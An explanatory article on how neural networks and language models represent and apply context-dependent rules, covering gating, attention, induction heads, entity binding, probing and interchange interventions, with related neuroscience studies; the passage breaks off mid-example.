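# Can neural networks represent and apply context reliably, and why are contextual rules hard to read from their weights?

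## What is a contextual rule, and when does a network have one?

A contextual rule is a mapping from inputs to responses that changes with some further condition, called the context variable. For example, drivers keep left in Britain and right in France, so the country is the context variable. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, a review of network models in neuroscience, similarly define context as an extra variable that modifies the mapping from stimuli to outputs. Artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, constantly have to follow such rules. It is often hard to tell whether a network has learned the intended rule or another that gives the same answers on the cases checked so far, and it is harder still to read the rule from the network's weights.

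The smallest useful example has three inputs. Two of them, a and b, are numbers between −1 and 1. The third, c, is the context, which is either 0 or 1. The output should be a when c = 0 and b when c = 1. So if a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, the output should be 0.8 when c = 0 and −0.3 when c = 1.

Neuroscientists have studied a closely related task. In an experiment by Mante and colleagues, monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes an artificial version with a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself over time. The network receives two signed numbers, representing evidence about motion and colour, and a context cue that determines which number should set the sign of the output.

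### Why separate effects do not add up to a contextual rule

The simplest way to combine three inputs is to give each its own effect and add the effects: f(a) + g(b) + h(c). No such sum can do the task, however complicated f, g and h are. If a moves from −1 to 1 while b stays fixed, the output must rise by 2 in context 0, where it equals a, and stay the same in context 1, where it equals b. But g(b) and h(c) stay constant during the move, so the sum changes by f(1) − f(−1) in both contexts, and this number can't be both 2 and 0.

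A sum can't approximate the rule closely either. When a changes from −1 to 1 and b changes from 1 to −1, the right output rises by 2 in context 0 and falls by 2 in context 1, but any sum changes by the same amount in both. The sum's change is therefore wrong by at least 2 in one of the contexts, so its output is wrong by at least 1 on one of the two inputs. The worst-case error of a model that always answers 0 is no larger.

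The task requires interaction between inputs, meaning that the effect of one has to depend on the value of another. The formula (1 − c)·a + c·b works because c multiplies the other two inputs and so switches their effects on and off. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse a version of the task in which each of the two features has six possible values, sorted into two categories. A model that only adds up one value for the context and one for each feature cannot learn even the training examples. If it also has values for pairs of these components, it can, in principle, get the task right on new combinations of features. The two features don't have to interact with each other, because the model can pair the context with each feature separately, and each pair gives the right answer when its feature is relevant and zero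 otherwise.

### Units, weights and activations

A neural network is a large formula built from small pieces called units. A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit with weight 1 on a, weight −1 on b, and a constant of 0 outputs 0.3 when a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and outputs 0 when a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before.

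A network needs a ReLU or another nonlinear function to represent a contextual rule. Without one, its layers would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums, so the whole network would reduce to f(a) + g(b) + h(c). Four ReLU units between input and output are enough for the a/b/c task.

Weights are the numbers that training sets, and activations are the numbers that the units compute for a particular input. Training usually starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right ones on many examples, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and are the same for every input. A network therefore has no separate set of weights for context 0 and context 1, so c can affect the output only through the activations.

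A language model is a network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The prompt is the text a user gives it to continue.

Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ from the training data in a stated way. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the price of an item lay between two bounds. They first used a form that is frequent in training text, then replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign or added typing errors. Neither change alters the rule, but accuracy fell from 96% to 91% with the new currency sign and to 80% with the typing errors. Huang and colleagues chose changes that lower accuracy, so these results show that such drops happen but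 don't measure how common they are. One possible cause of a drop is a shortcut, a rule that agrees with the intended one on the training data but not elsewhere.

### Where the rule and the context come from

In the simplest case, the rule is in the weights and the cue is in the input. For example, training a network on the a/b/c task fixes what c means, and each new input includes its own value of c. The network for motion and colour is another example.

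A language model can get the rule itself from the prompt. A user can tell the model to repeat the first number when a flag is 0 and the second when it is 1, or give a few solved examples instead. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a prompt zero-shot if it has no solved examples, one-shot if it has one, and few-shot if it has several. In-context learning is picking up a task from the prompt without any change to the weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explains that researchers often contrast it with in-weights learning.

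In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for extending the term "in-context learning" to any task in which earlier parts of a sequence help to predict later ones. They include following instructions, playing a role and working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. This is a small example of a contextual rule, because the last word determines what "it" means.

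The distinction between a rule in the weights and a rule in the prompt can be blurry. Lampinen and colleagues point to earlier work in which models did well even though the solved examples in the prompt had random answers. The examples seem to have cued a task the models already knew, without teaching them anything new.

Sometimes nothing in the input names the context, and the network has to infer it. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested this with a game played by people and language models. A player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", answers left or right, and learns how much money the answer earned. At some point, without warning, every correct answer flips. The first answer after the flip is almost bound to be wrong, but the next one, which concerns a different word, tests whether the player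 has inferred the switch. A player who has inferred it will get that answer right, while one who has only memorised four answers will get it wrong and have to relearn each word separately. In the sessions that Zeng and Wang classed as showing inference, accuracy on that answer was above 90% for people and about 80% for models. Such sessions were much rarer among models, making up 16.2% of the total for a set of base models and 76.1% after further training on sequences from the game.

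In that game, the evidence about the context is in the text of past rounds, but a network can also store it in a dedicated part of itself. *Sparks of cognitive flexibility* (2025) describes WiNN, a network that responds to images under changing rules. With all its weights frozen and only an internal context state free to change, WiNN adapted to rules it had never trained on, though less well than to those it had.

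### Four tests

Suppose someone trains a network on the a/b/c task and reports that it has learned the rule. They could base that claim on at least four tests, and a network can pass any one of them and fail the next.

The weakest is giving the right answers on familiar inputs. Suppose a equals b in every training example. A network that copies a and ignores c would then get everything right in both contexts, and its activations would contain no trace of c. Real training data are rarely this extreme, but the same problem arises whenever the data do not distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut.

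A stricter test uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a variable, here the value of c, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its middle layer has three units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output has weight 1 on the unit with the full sum and weight 0 on the other two. A probe can therefore read i + j perfectly from a unit that has no effect on the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows the same in trained networks with controlled experiments, where probes recovered properties with high accuracy even though the task did not require them. A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the variable is absent,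 since the network may hold it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

Language models can also have information without using it. In Zeng and Wang's game, just before a new word appeared, a simple classifier could tell the current context from the model's activations with an accuracy of about 0.90 even in sessions where the model failed to act on the switch, compared with 0.93 in successful sessions. The sessions differed more in how consistently the activations encoded the context in roughly the same direction, whatever else was going on. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers a mechanism for a similar gap. During the training of the language model Pythia-6.9B, the activations carried the grammatical number of a sentence's subject before the model's outputs reflected it. A classifier can find any direction that separates singular from plural, but the model's output step reads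 along its own directions, and the information stays unused until the two line up.

To test whether a network uses its context signal, researchers change the signal and observe the output. The standard method is the interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues illustrate with addition. In their example, a network seems to compute x + y first and then add z. They run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activations that supposedly hold x + y with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the network does compute the sum this way, the answer must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the a/b/c task, researchers would run the network on a = 0.8, b = −0.3, c = 0, replace its context signal with the one from a run with c = 1, and expect the output to be −0.3 instead of 0.8.

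Passing this test is much better evidence than a successful probe, but only if researchers restrict in advance which activations, or combinations of them, can count as the signal, for example by allowing only linear mappings. With enough freedom in that choice, the test means nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them may be arbitrarily complex. They even got a perfect score on a language task from models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

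The last test is whether the behaviour holds out of distribution. A network might suppress *a* in context 1 by subtracting a fixed amount from it, which passes every intervention on familiar inputs but fails once *a* exceeds that amount. Huang and colleagues studied a task with a well-understood mechanism, in which a model reads a sentence with two names and must finish it with the one that occurs only once. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 98% of the time on standard sentences but 71% of the time on rephrased ones. Even so, checking whether the model had computed the mechanism's key internal variables was the best way to predict which answers would be right in 8 of the 10 out-of-distribution settings they tried, across five tasks.

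Passing this test shows only that a network follows the rule over the range tested. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* with an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has acted in line with addition, but also with "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite record of right answers can rule out every operation of this kind. The argument applies to people too, so it doesn't show a defect specific to networks. In practice, though, the models that Barman and colleagues tested on addition were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

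### Representing, applying and extracting

These tests bear on different claims, which are easy to confuse. The claim that a network represents the context is about its activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set three conditions for representation: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the activations could misrepresent the property. Probes test the first condition and interventions test the second. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

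A network applies a rule when it gives the response the rule requires, on both familiar and new inputs. It can represent the context well and still apply the rule badly, as in the failed sessions of Zeng and Wang's game. It can also apply the rule over a limited range without representing the context, as the network that copies *a* does.

A person extracts a rule by using the network's weights and activations to work out and state what the network computes. None of the four tests does this, because each starts from a guess. A researcher must already know to look for c before training a probe for it, and an interchange intervention needs a candidate algorithm to compare with the network. An extracted rule is a faithful explanation only if it describes the computation the network performs. Predicting the outputs is not enough, because different computations can produce the same outputs. For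 example, a network could solve the a/b/c task by selecting one of the two inputs, or by starting with a and adding b − a when c = 1.

A variable can be easier to find in a network built by hand than in one trained on examples. Geiger and colleagues built a small ReLU network that compares two pairs of inputs, in which two units together record whether the first pair is equal. Both units are zero if it is, and one is positive if it is not. In a network that had learned a similar task from examples, no group of units recorded the corresponding variable. The researchers found it only after rotating the coordinates of a whole layer, and they knew which variable they were looking for.

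## How can a small network switch between rules?

### Four units for the a/b/c task

These four ReLU units solve the a/b/c task exactly:

- h1 = ReLU(a − 2c)
- h2 = ReLU(−a − 2c)
- h3 = ReLU(b − 2 + 2c)
- h4 = ReLU(−b − 2 + 2c)

The output is h1 − h2 + h3 − h4.

A single ReLU unit can't output a negative number, but ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) equals a whatever its sign. A pair of units, h1 and h2, can therefore represent a, and a second pair, h3 and h4, can represent b. The context switches off one pair by lowering the totals of its units by 2. In context 0, h1 − h2 equals a. The totals of h3 and h4 are b − 2 and −b − 2, which are both negative when b lies between −1 and 1, so both units output zero and b has no effect. In context 1, the totals of h1 and h2 are a − 2 and −a − 2, so both output zero when a is in the same range, and h3 − h4 equals b.

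The table shows the calculation for the earlier example, a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, in both contexts, and then for two inputs that the task does not include.

| | c = 0, a = 0.8, b = −0.3 | c = 1, a = 0.8, b = −0.3 | c = 0, a = 0.5, b = 5 | c = 0.5, a = 0.8, b = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| h4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0.8 | −0.3 | 3.5 | 0 |

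The network makes no errors within the task's range, but subtracting 2 suppresses b only while b is at most 2. When b = 5 in context 0, the remaining 3 is added to the output, giving 3.5 instead of 0.5. Subtracting 100 would still fail for inputs above 100.

No ReLU network of fixed size that receives c as an ordinary input can follow the rule for all values of a and b. If a and b are multiplied by a number t, the contributions of c and of the constants stay the same size, so they matter less as t grows. The output divided by t therefore approaches the output of the same network without the context input or constants. This limit is the same in both contexts, but the rule requires a in one and b in the other. For the four-unit network, the limit is a + b.

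The task does not define a right answer for c = 0.5. The network subtracts 1 from the totals of all four units, so it outputs 0 for every a and b between −1 and 1. The formula (1 − c)·a + c·b gives the average of a and b instead. The network and the formula agree on every example with c = 0 or c = 1, so no amount of such data could distinguish them.

### Multiplicative gates

The leak disappears if the network multiplies by the context signal instead of subtracting it. A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies an activation. The formula (1 − c)·a + c·b has two gates, 1 − c and c. When c = 0, b has no effect on the output, however large it is. Gates in trained networks are usually less exact because they often come from a sigmoid, a smooth function that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching either. With a gate of 0.01, an irrelevant input of 5 still adds 0.05 to the output,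 and this error grows in proportion to the input.

Many network designs use this kind of multiplication. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), for example, computes gates that control how much of its previous state it replaces. Attention, a central operation in language models, also multiplies activations by other activations.

Kim (2026), in *Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task*, tested a model in which the context selects a whole matrix. A recurrent network first computes its state z, a list of 32 numbers, without receiving the context. The model then replaces z with z + 0.1·W_c·z, where W_c is one matrix in context A and another in context B. Kim trained it to move through a maze with two possible goals, where the right goal changed once per episode. It performed about as well as the best of several networks with 8 to 64 extra numbers in their state. This shows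 that the method can work, but the comparison is uneven because the larger networks received no context signal.

### Selecting evidence over time

In a recurrent network, the context can also change how activity develops after an input arrives. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, proposed this mechanism to explain the experiment in which two monkeys responded to moving coloured dots with eye movements. A common view was that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions.

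The recordings did not fit the view that irrelevant input is filtered out early. Most neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, context and the coming choice, so Mante and colleagues analysed the population as a whole. They treated its activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and found a separate direction in that space for each of these variables. When the monkey was judging colour, strong motion moved the activity further in the motion direction than medium-strength motion did when the monkey was judging motion, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. The evidence was less clear for colour in the second monkey, where early filtering remained possible.

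Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task, specifying only the correct final answer. The trained network reproduced the main patterns in the recordings, and its mechanism consisted of a line attractor and a selection vector.

A simplified example with three quantities shows how they work. Let x be the evidence accumulated towards a choice, y the current motion signal and z the current colour signal. In the motion context, they change over time as follows:

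dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −y, dz/dt = −z

If a burst of motion evidence sets y to 0.5, x rises by 0.5 as y fades to zero. A burst of colour evidence fades without affecting x. In the colour context, the first equation becomes dx/dt = z, so colour evidence changes x and motion evidence fades without affecting it. Once y and z are zero, x stays where it is. Every point on the x axis is therefore a resting state, and activity returns to this line, the line attractor, after each burst.

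The selection vector shows how much each kind of input will eventually change x. It is (1, 1, 0) in the motion context and (1, 0, 1) in the colour context. Multiplying it entry by entry with an input and adding the results gives the final change in x. The same motion burst, (0, 0.5, 0), therefore changes x by 0.5 in the motion context and by 0 in the colour context.

Fixed weights can produce both sets of dynamics because the units are nonlinear. The context signal shifts each unit's total input to a different part of its response curve, where the slope may differ. The same connection then passes on a change strongly in one context and weakly in the other. The four-unit network is an extreme case because the slope of a ReLU is either 1 or 0.

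*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, which Mante co-wrote, later revised the description of the line attractor. It reduced the 100-unit network of 2013 to an equation in one variable that still reproduced the network's decisions. While evidence arrives, the network has two stable states, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. The relevant input moves the unstable point, which changes the choice that the activity settles into. The line of resting states describes the network only approximately, and only while there is no sensory input.

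### Equal accuracy, different mechanisms

A network that performs the task need not use a changing selection vector. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out the alternatives mathematically and looked for them in rats. Let i be the change in activity that a piece of evidence causes at first, and s the selection vector, so that s·i is its eventual effect on the choice. This effect has to be larger when the evidence is relevant than when it is irrelevant. The difference between the two contexts can always be written as

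s₁·i₁ − s₂·i₂ = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī,

where a bar means the average over the two contexts and Δ means the difference between them. The term Δs·ī is the contribution of a changing selection vector, as in the network of Mante and colleagues. The term s̄·Δi is the contribution of a changing input. Pagan and colleagues divide it further, according to whether the input changes along the choice direction, which affects the choice at once, or in other directions, which affects it only after the network's dynamics have had time to act. Any mixture of these contributions can solve the task, provided that the choice direction is the same in both contexts, as it roughly was in the rats and monkeys.

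The rats heard 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or the right and had a high or low pitch. In one context, the rats had to turn towards the side with more pulses, and in the other they had to turn right if most pulses were high and left if most were low. All performed well after training. In recordings from seven rats, the effect of context on the response to a pulse appeared almost immediately in some and built up slowly in others. This timing even varied between location and pitch within the same rat.

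The difference also appeared in behaviour. If the context takes time to act on a pulse, it should make less difference to pulses that arrive just before the decision. Pagan and colleagues found the predicted relationship between brain activity and the influence of early and late pulses, with a correlation of −0.73. So the rats had similar accuracy but differed in some details of their behaviour. The measurements separate fast from slow mechanisms, but they can't show whether a slow effect comes from a changing selection vector or from inputs that change in other directions, because the selection vector can't be observed directly.

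Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 recurrent networks from random starting weights. Most came to rely on a changing selection vector, as in 2013. But the researchers could build networks with any mixture of the mechanisms, and all of these produced average activity much like that recorded in the monkeys. The mechanism that training usually finds is therefore weak evidence about the one a brain uses. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted models to the monkey recordings themselves and found that a model with context-dependent dynamics and one with slightly modified inputs fitted equally well.

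### How the starting weights shape the solution

The size of a network's random starting weights affects which solution it reaches. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) reviews two forms of learning. Large starting weights lead to lazy learning, in which the weights into the hidden layer (the units between input and output) barely change. These weights mix the inputs at random, and training mostly adjusts the output weights to use the mixtures. Small starting weights lead to rich learning, in which the weights into the hidden layer change substantially and come to reflect the structure of the task.

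Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, compared lazy and rich networks on a contextual rule. The networks had one layer of ReLU units and saw images of a blurred spot. They had to report its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks handled noisy images better. Rich networks also had simpler activity, which the researchers could reduce to its three main directions of variation without any loss of accuracy, while lazy networks needed eight.

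In the lazy networks, the activations preserved both positions in both contexts, much as the input did. The rich networks, like the four-unit network, largely removed the irrelevant position and represented the two relevant ones along perpendicular directions. Up to about 60% of their hidden units were active in only one context, because the two context inputs pushed these units in opposite directions. Ablating them cut accuracy to about 70%, roughly what a network would achieve by using one compromise rule in both contexts. Ablating the units that ignored the context did not reduce accuracy. In the lazy networks, ablating either group had about the same effect.

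The two kinds of network still have something in common in their weights. As long as the same units stay active, the output of such a network is a weighted sum of its inputs. For the a/b/c task, the coefficient of a is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's input weight from a times its output weight. This sum has to be 1 in context 0 and 0 in context 1. The four-unit network achieves this with separate units for a and b. A lazy network can achieve it with units that respond to random mixtures of a and b, if the unwanted contributions cancel. Ostojic and Fusi conclude that the task requires a particular relationship between input and output weights, but not units that respond to only one feature. A researcher who looked only at how individual units respond could therefore miss the structure that makes a lazy network work.

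Flesch and colleagues also compared their networks with human brains. They asked 32 people to decide whether to plant pictured trees, based on leaf density in one context and branch density in the other. Accuracy rose from 64% to 88% with training. Brain scans during the final test showed that activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex resembled activity in the rich networks. The feature that was irrelevant in each context was compressed, and the relevant features lay along perpendicular directions. The early visual cortex did not show this pattern. People whose brain activity matched the pattern more closely tended to keep the two rules apart better, though the correlations were modest, between 0.27 and 0.38.

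In the recordings of Mante and colleagues, the same pattern fitted best in one monkey, while the other monkey's activity mostly reflected a single feature. Flesch and colleagues had swapped the colour and motion labels in their figures for this analysis, and later corrected them.

The networks resemble brains in how their activity is arranged, but this does not show that brains learn the same way. Flesch and colleagues use the starting weights to produce different arrangements, not to model connections in the brain. They could also produce the rich pattern from large starting weights by penalizing large weights during training.

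The order of training also matters, and it affects people and networks differently. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) trained a standard network on the spot task. When examples from the two contexts alternated at random, the network learned both rules perfectly. When it was trained on all examples of one context before the other, it applied the second rule in both contexts, regardless of the context signal. The signal never changed within a block, so the network could learn each rule without using it. People in the tree task, however, did better after training in blocks. The researchers could reproduce the human pattern only by adding context signals that carried over from one trial to the next and an extra learning step that strengthened the links between context inputs and relevant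 hidden units.

Perpendicular representations are not necessary for good performance either. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (2025) reports that mice developed clearly separate activity patterns for situations that looked alike but required different predictions. Several types of network predicted the next input accurately in the same task, but their activity in such situations remained highly similar. Accurate output requires activity to differ only along the directions that the output weights use, and does not constrain the rest of the activity.

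### When nothing signals the context

In most of these experiments, the network receives an input that identifies the context. Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026), in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*, left that input out. They showed 50 people a stream of 1,600 pictures of objects, arranged in pairs. For example, object X always came before Y in context A and before Z in context B. Four of the five pairs depended on the context, which changed every 50 pairs without a signal. The participants did not know about the pairs and only had to report whether each object carried a "×" or a "+".

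Afterwards, the participants saw three pairs from one context and the first object of another pair, and chose which of two objects should come next. In the most informative questions, called direct conflicts, the wrong option would have been right in the other context. Someone who had learned only which objects can follow X would have no basis for choosing between Y and Z. People scored above chance on direct conflicts in both contexts. Another 50 people, who saw the context marked by a black or white border, did about equally well.

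Peck and colleagues then trained GRU networks with 150 hidden units to predict the next object, giving them as many pictures as the people had seen. They drew the starting weights at random between −r and r, and trained 50 networks for each of eight values of r, from 0.08, the default in their software, to 1.4. They then froze the weights of all 400 networks and gave them the same kind of test.

Networks with small starting weights (r = 0.08 or 0.2) answered about 90% of the context-dependent questions correctly for context B, which came last in training, but less than 60% for context A. They scored well below chance on direct conflicts in context A because they kept giving the answer for B. Networks with large starting weights scored near chance on direct conflicts in both contexts. Only networks with r = 0.6 scored above chance on direct conflicts in both.

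The effect for context A was modest. The average score was about 0.4 standard deviations above chance (t(49) = 2.81), so if the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of the networks were at or below chance. Each network also answered only eight direct-conflict questions per context. The statistical support is weak too. Peck and colleagues report p = 0.004, which matches a one-sided test, although they describe their tests as two-sided. A two-sided test gives about 0.007, just above the threshold of 0.00625 after correcting for eight comparisons. The result for context B was much clearer (t(49) = 6.94).

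The networks with r = 0.6 also represented the context differently. In networks with small starting weights, relatively few hidden units responded differently in the two contexts. With r = 0.6, the same object produced clearly different patterns across the hidden layer depending on the context, and these patterns differed more than at any other setting. A signal spread across many units is harder to find than one held in a single unit. Among the 300 networks with r of 0.4 or more, those whose patterns differed more did slightly better on direct conflicts, with each standard deviation of difference corresponding to 2 to 3 percentage points. This is a correlation, and Peck and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the pattern caused the better scores.

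Small starting weights helped in the spot task but failed here, possibly because small weights slow learning and these networks made only 1,599 predictions in training. The networks learned which objects could follow which, but they took longer to adjust after a change of context, and the six objects before each test question may have been too few for them to adjust. The best starting scale therefore seems to depend on the task and the amount of training.

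### Reusing parts across tasks

A network that learns many tasks could build a separate mechanism for each, or share parts between them. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained single recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks and found groups of units that specialised in particular operations and served several tasks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found similar sharing in how activity develops over time. Their networks reused dynamical motifs in different tasks that needed the same step of a computation. A dynamical motif is a pattern of activity, such as an attractor, that carries out one such step.

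In those networks, sharing emerged from training on many tasks together. Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse and continual learning*, built sharing into the design so that a network could learn tasks one after another. They used six tasks, such as responding towards a stimulus or in the opposite direction, either after a delay or from memory. Each task is a sequence of steps, and some steps occur in more than one task. One part of the system estimates the current step. The other part is a recurrent network whose weight matrix has a separate component for each step. The system multiplies each component by the estimated probability of its step and adds up the results, so the inferred context gates the network's weights.

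This system forgot less of its earlier tasks than two established methods for learning tasks in sequence, and it needed only a few examples to learn new tasks made up of familiar steps. But it is given a label that identifies the task, so it only has to infer the current step within that task.

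## How do language models carry context from the prompt to the answer?

The small networks above usually receive the context through a separate input. In a language model, the context is part of the text, possibly thousands of words before the point where the answer depends on it, so the model has to find it and carry it to that point. Most language models do this with attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) made the core of a network design called the transformer.

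### Attention

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds its results to these lists, which researchers call the residual stream. Information moves between tokens only through attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer.

A head multiplies each token's numbers by three fixed matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies. The formula is

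Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of tokens. The head computes this score by multiplying one token's query and the other's key entry by entry and adding the products. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1.

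A single head can nearly solve the a/b/c task. Suppose the input is three tokens, a = 0.8, b = −0.3 and c, and the head computes the answer at the third token. The keys depend only on position, the values are a, b and 0, and the third token's query is (6 − 6c, 6c).

| | Token a | Token b | Token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Value | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Score if c = 0, query (6, 0) | 6/√2 = 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
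| Share if c = 0 | 0.972 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Score if c = 1, query (0, 6) | 0 | 6/√2 = 4.24 | 0 |
| Share if c = 1 | 0.014 | 0.972 | 0.014 |

In context 0, the output is 0.972 × 0.8 + 0.014 × (−0.3) = 0.773. In context 1, it is −0.280. Replacing the 6 with a larger number would bring the outputs closer to 0.8 and −0.3.

The head's weights are the same in both contexts, but they produce a different query in each, and therefore different shares. The output is the sum of the values weighted by these shares, which the head computes for each input, so the same weights can copy a from one prompt and b from the next. The shares are usually called "attention weights", although they are activations. They also leak, like the sigmoid gates described earlier. If b were 5 in context 0, it would add 0.07 to the output.

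### Induction heads

Continuing a pattern is one of the simplest things a model can do with its prompt. After the sequence A B C A B, the next token is probably C. To predict it, an attention head at the second B has to find the token that came after the first B. This is difficult because the token C by itself carries no information about what preceded it.

Two heads in different layers solve this together. A previous-token head in an early layer adds the identity of the previous token to each token's numbers, so C's numbers now show that it follows B. In a later layer, an induction head's query at the second B matches the key of any token that follows a B, so the head reads from C and makes C more likely as the next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. The weights don't need to contain a link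 between B and C, because the prompt supplies the pair.

The main early evidence came from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In small models made only of attention layers, induction heads appeared at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in the use of context, and ablating them reversed part of the gain. The measure of context use was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ablating most other heads seemed to improve this score, because a model that has become worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from the context.

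Later work supports a causal role for induction heads but finds that other parts of the model also contribute. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the strongest induction head in small open models and found that they became worse at copying from the prompt. In Pythia-70M, however, ablating this head lowered the copying score by 1.41, while ablating the block of ordinary units in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Copying is also spread over many heads in larger models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. These models became worse at repeating a random sequence as the distance to the first copy grew, even within the lengths they had trained on.

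*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proved that the two-layer induction-head circuit can give some weight to partial matches as well as exact ones. If the last three tokens have appeared together only once before, the one token that followed them is weak evidence, so it helps to also consider what followed the last two tokens or the last one. Statistical language models did this long before transformers, and small trained transformers turned out to do the same.

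### Binding attributes to entities

A prompt might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok". Since Bob may live somewhere else in another prompt, the model has to record in its activations which country belongs to which person, a task known as the binding problem.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models attach a matching label, or binding ID, to both members of a pair. Under this proposal, if a prompt pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, the first pair gets label 0 and the second gets label 1. The activations at "Alice" are then the sum of a vector for Alice and a vector for label 0, and those at "France" are the sum of a vector for France and a corresponding vector for label 0. To answer a question about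 Bob, the model selects the country with Bob's label.

If a label is simply added to the rest of an activation, researchers can change it by addition too. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between labels 1 and 0 by averaging over many prompts. They added this difference to the activations of the first country and subtracted it from those of the second, which should swap the two labels. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99% to 0%, because the model now gave the other person's country. Swapping the people's labels instead had the same effect. Swapping both the people's and the countries' labels restored accuracy to 97%, since the labels matched again. Using random vectors instead of the estimated difference changed almost nothing. This is strong evidence that the model uses these labels to match people with countries, at least when the prompt contains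 two pairs.

The label appears to be related to the order of the pairs. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found directions in the activations that encode whether a pair comes first, second or third, and changing the activations along these directions changed the binding. This suggests that a model asked about Bob identifies his pair as the second and then retrieves the second country.

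With longer lists, that account fails. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used prompts with up to 20 groups and designed interventions for which three possible mechanisms predict different answers. One of their examples works as follows:

- The original prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves.
- A second prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.
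- The researchers take the activations at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put them into the run on the original prompt.

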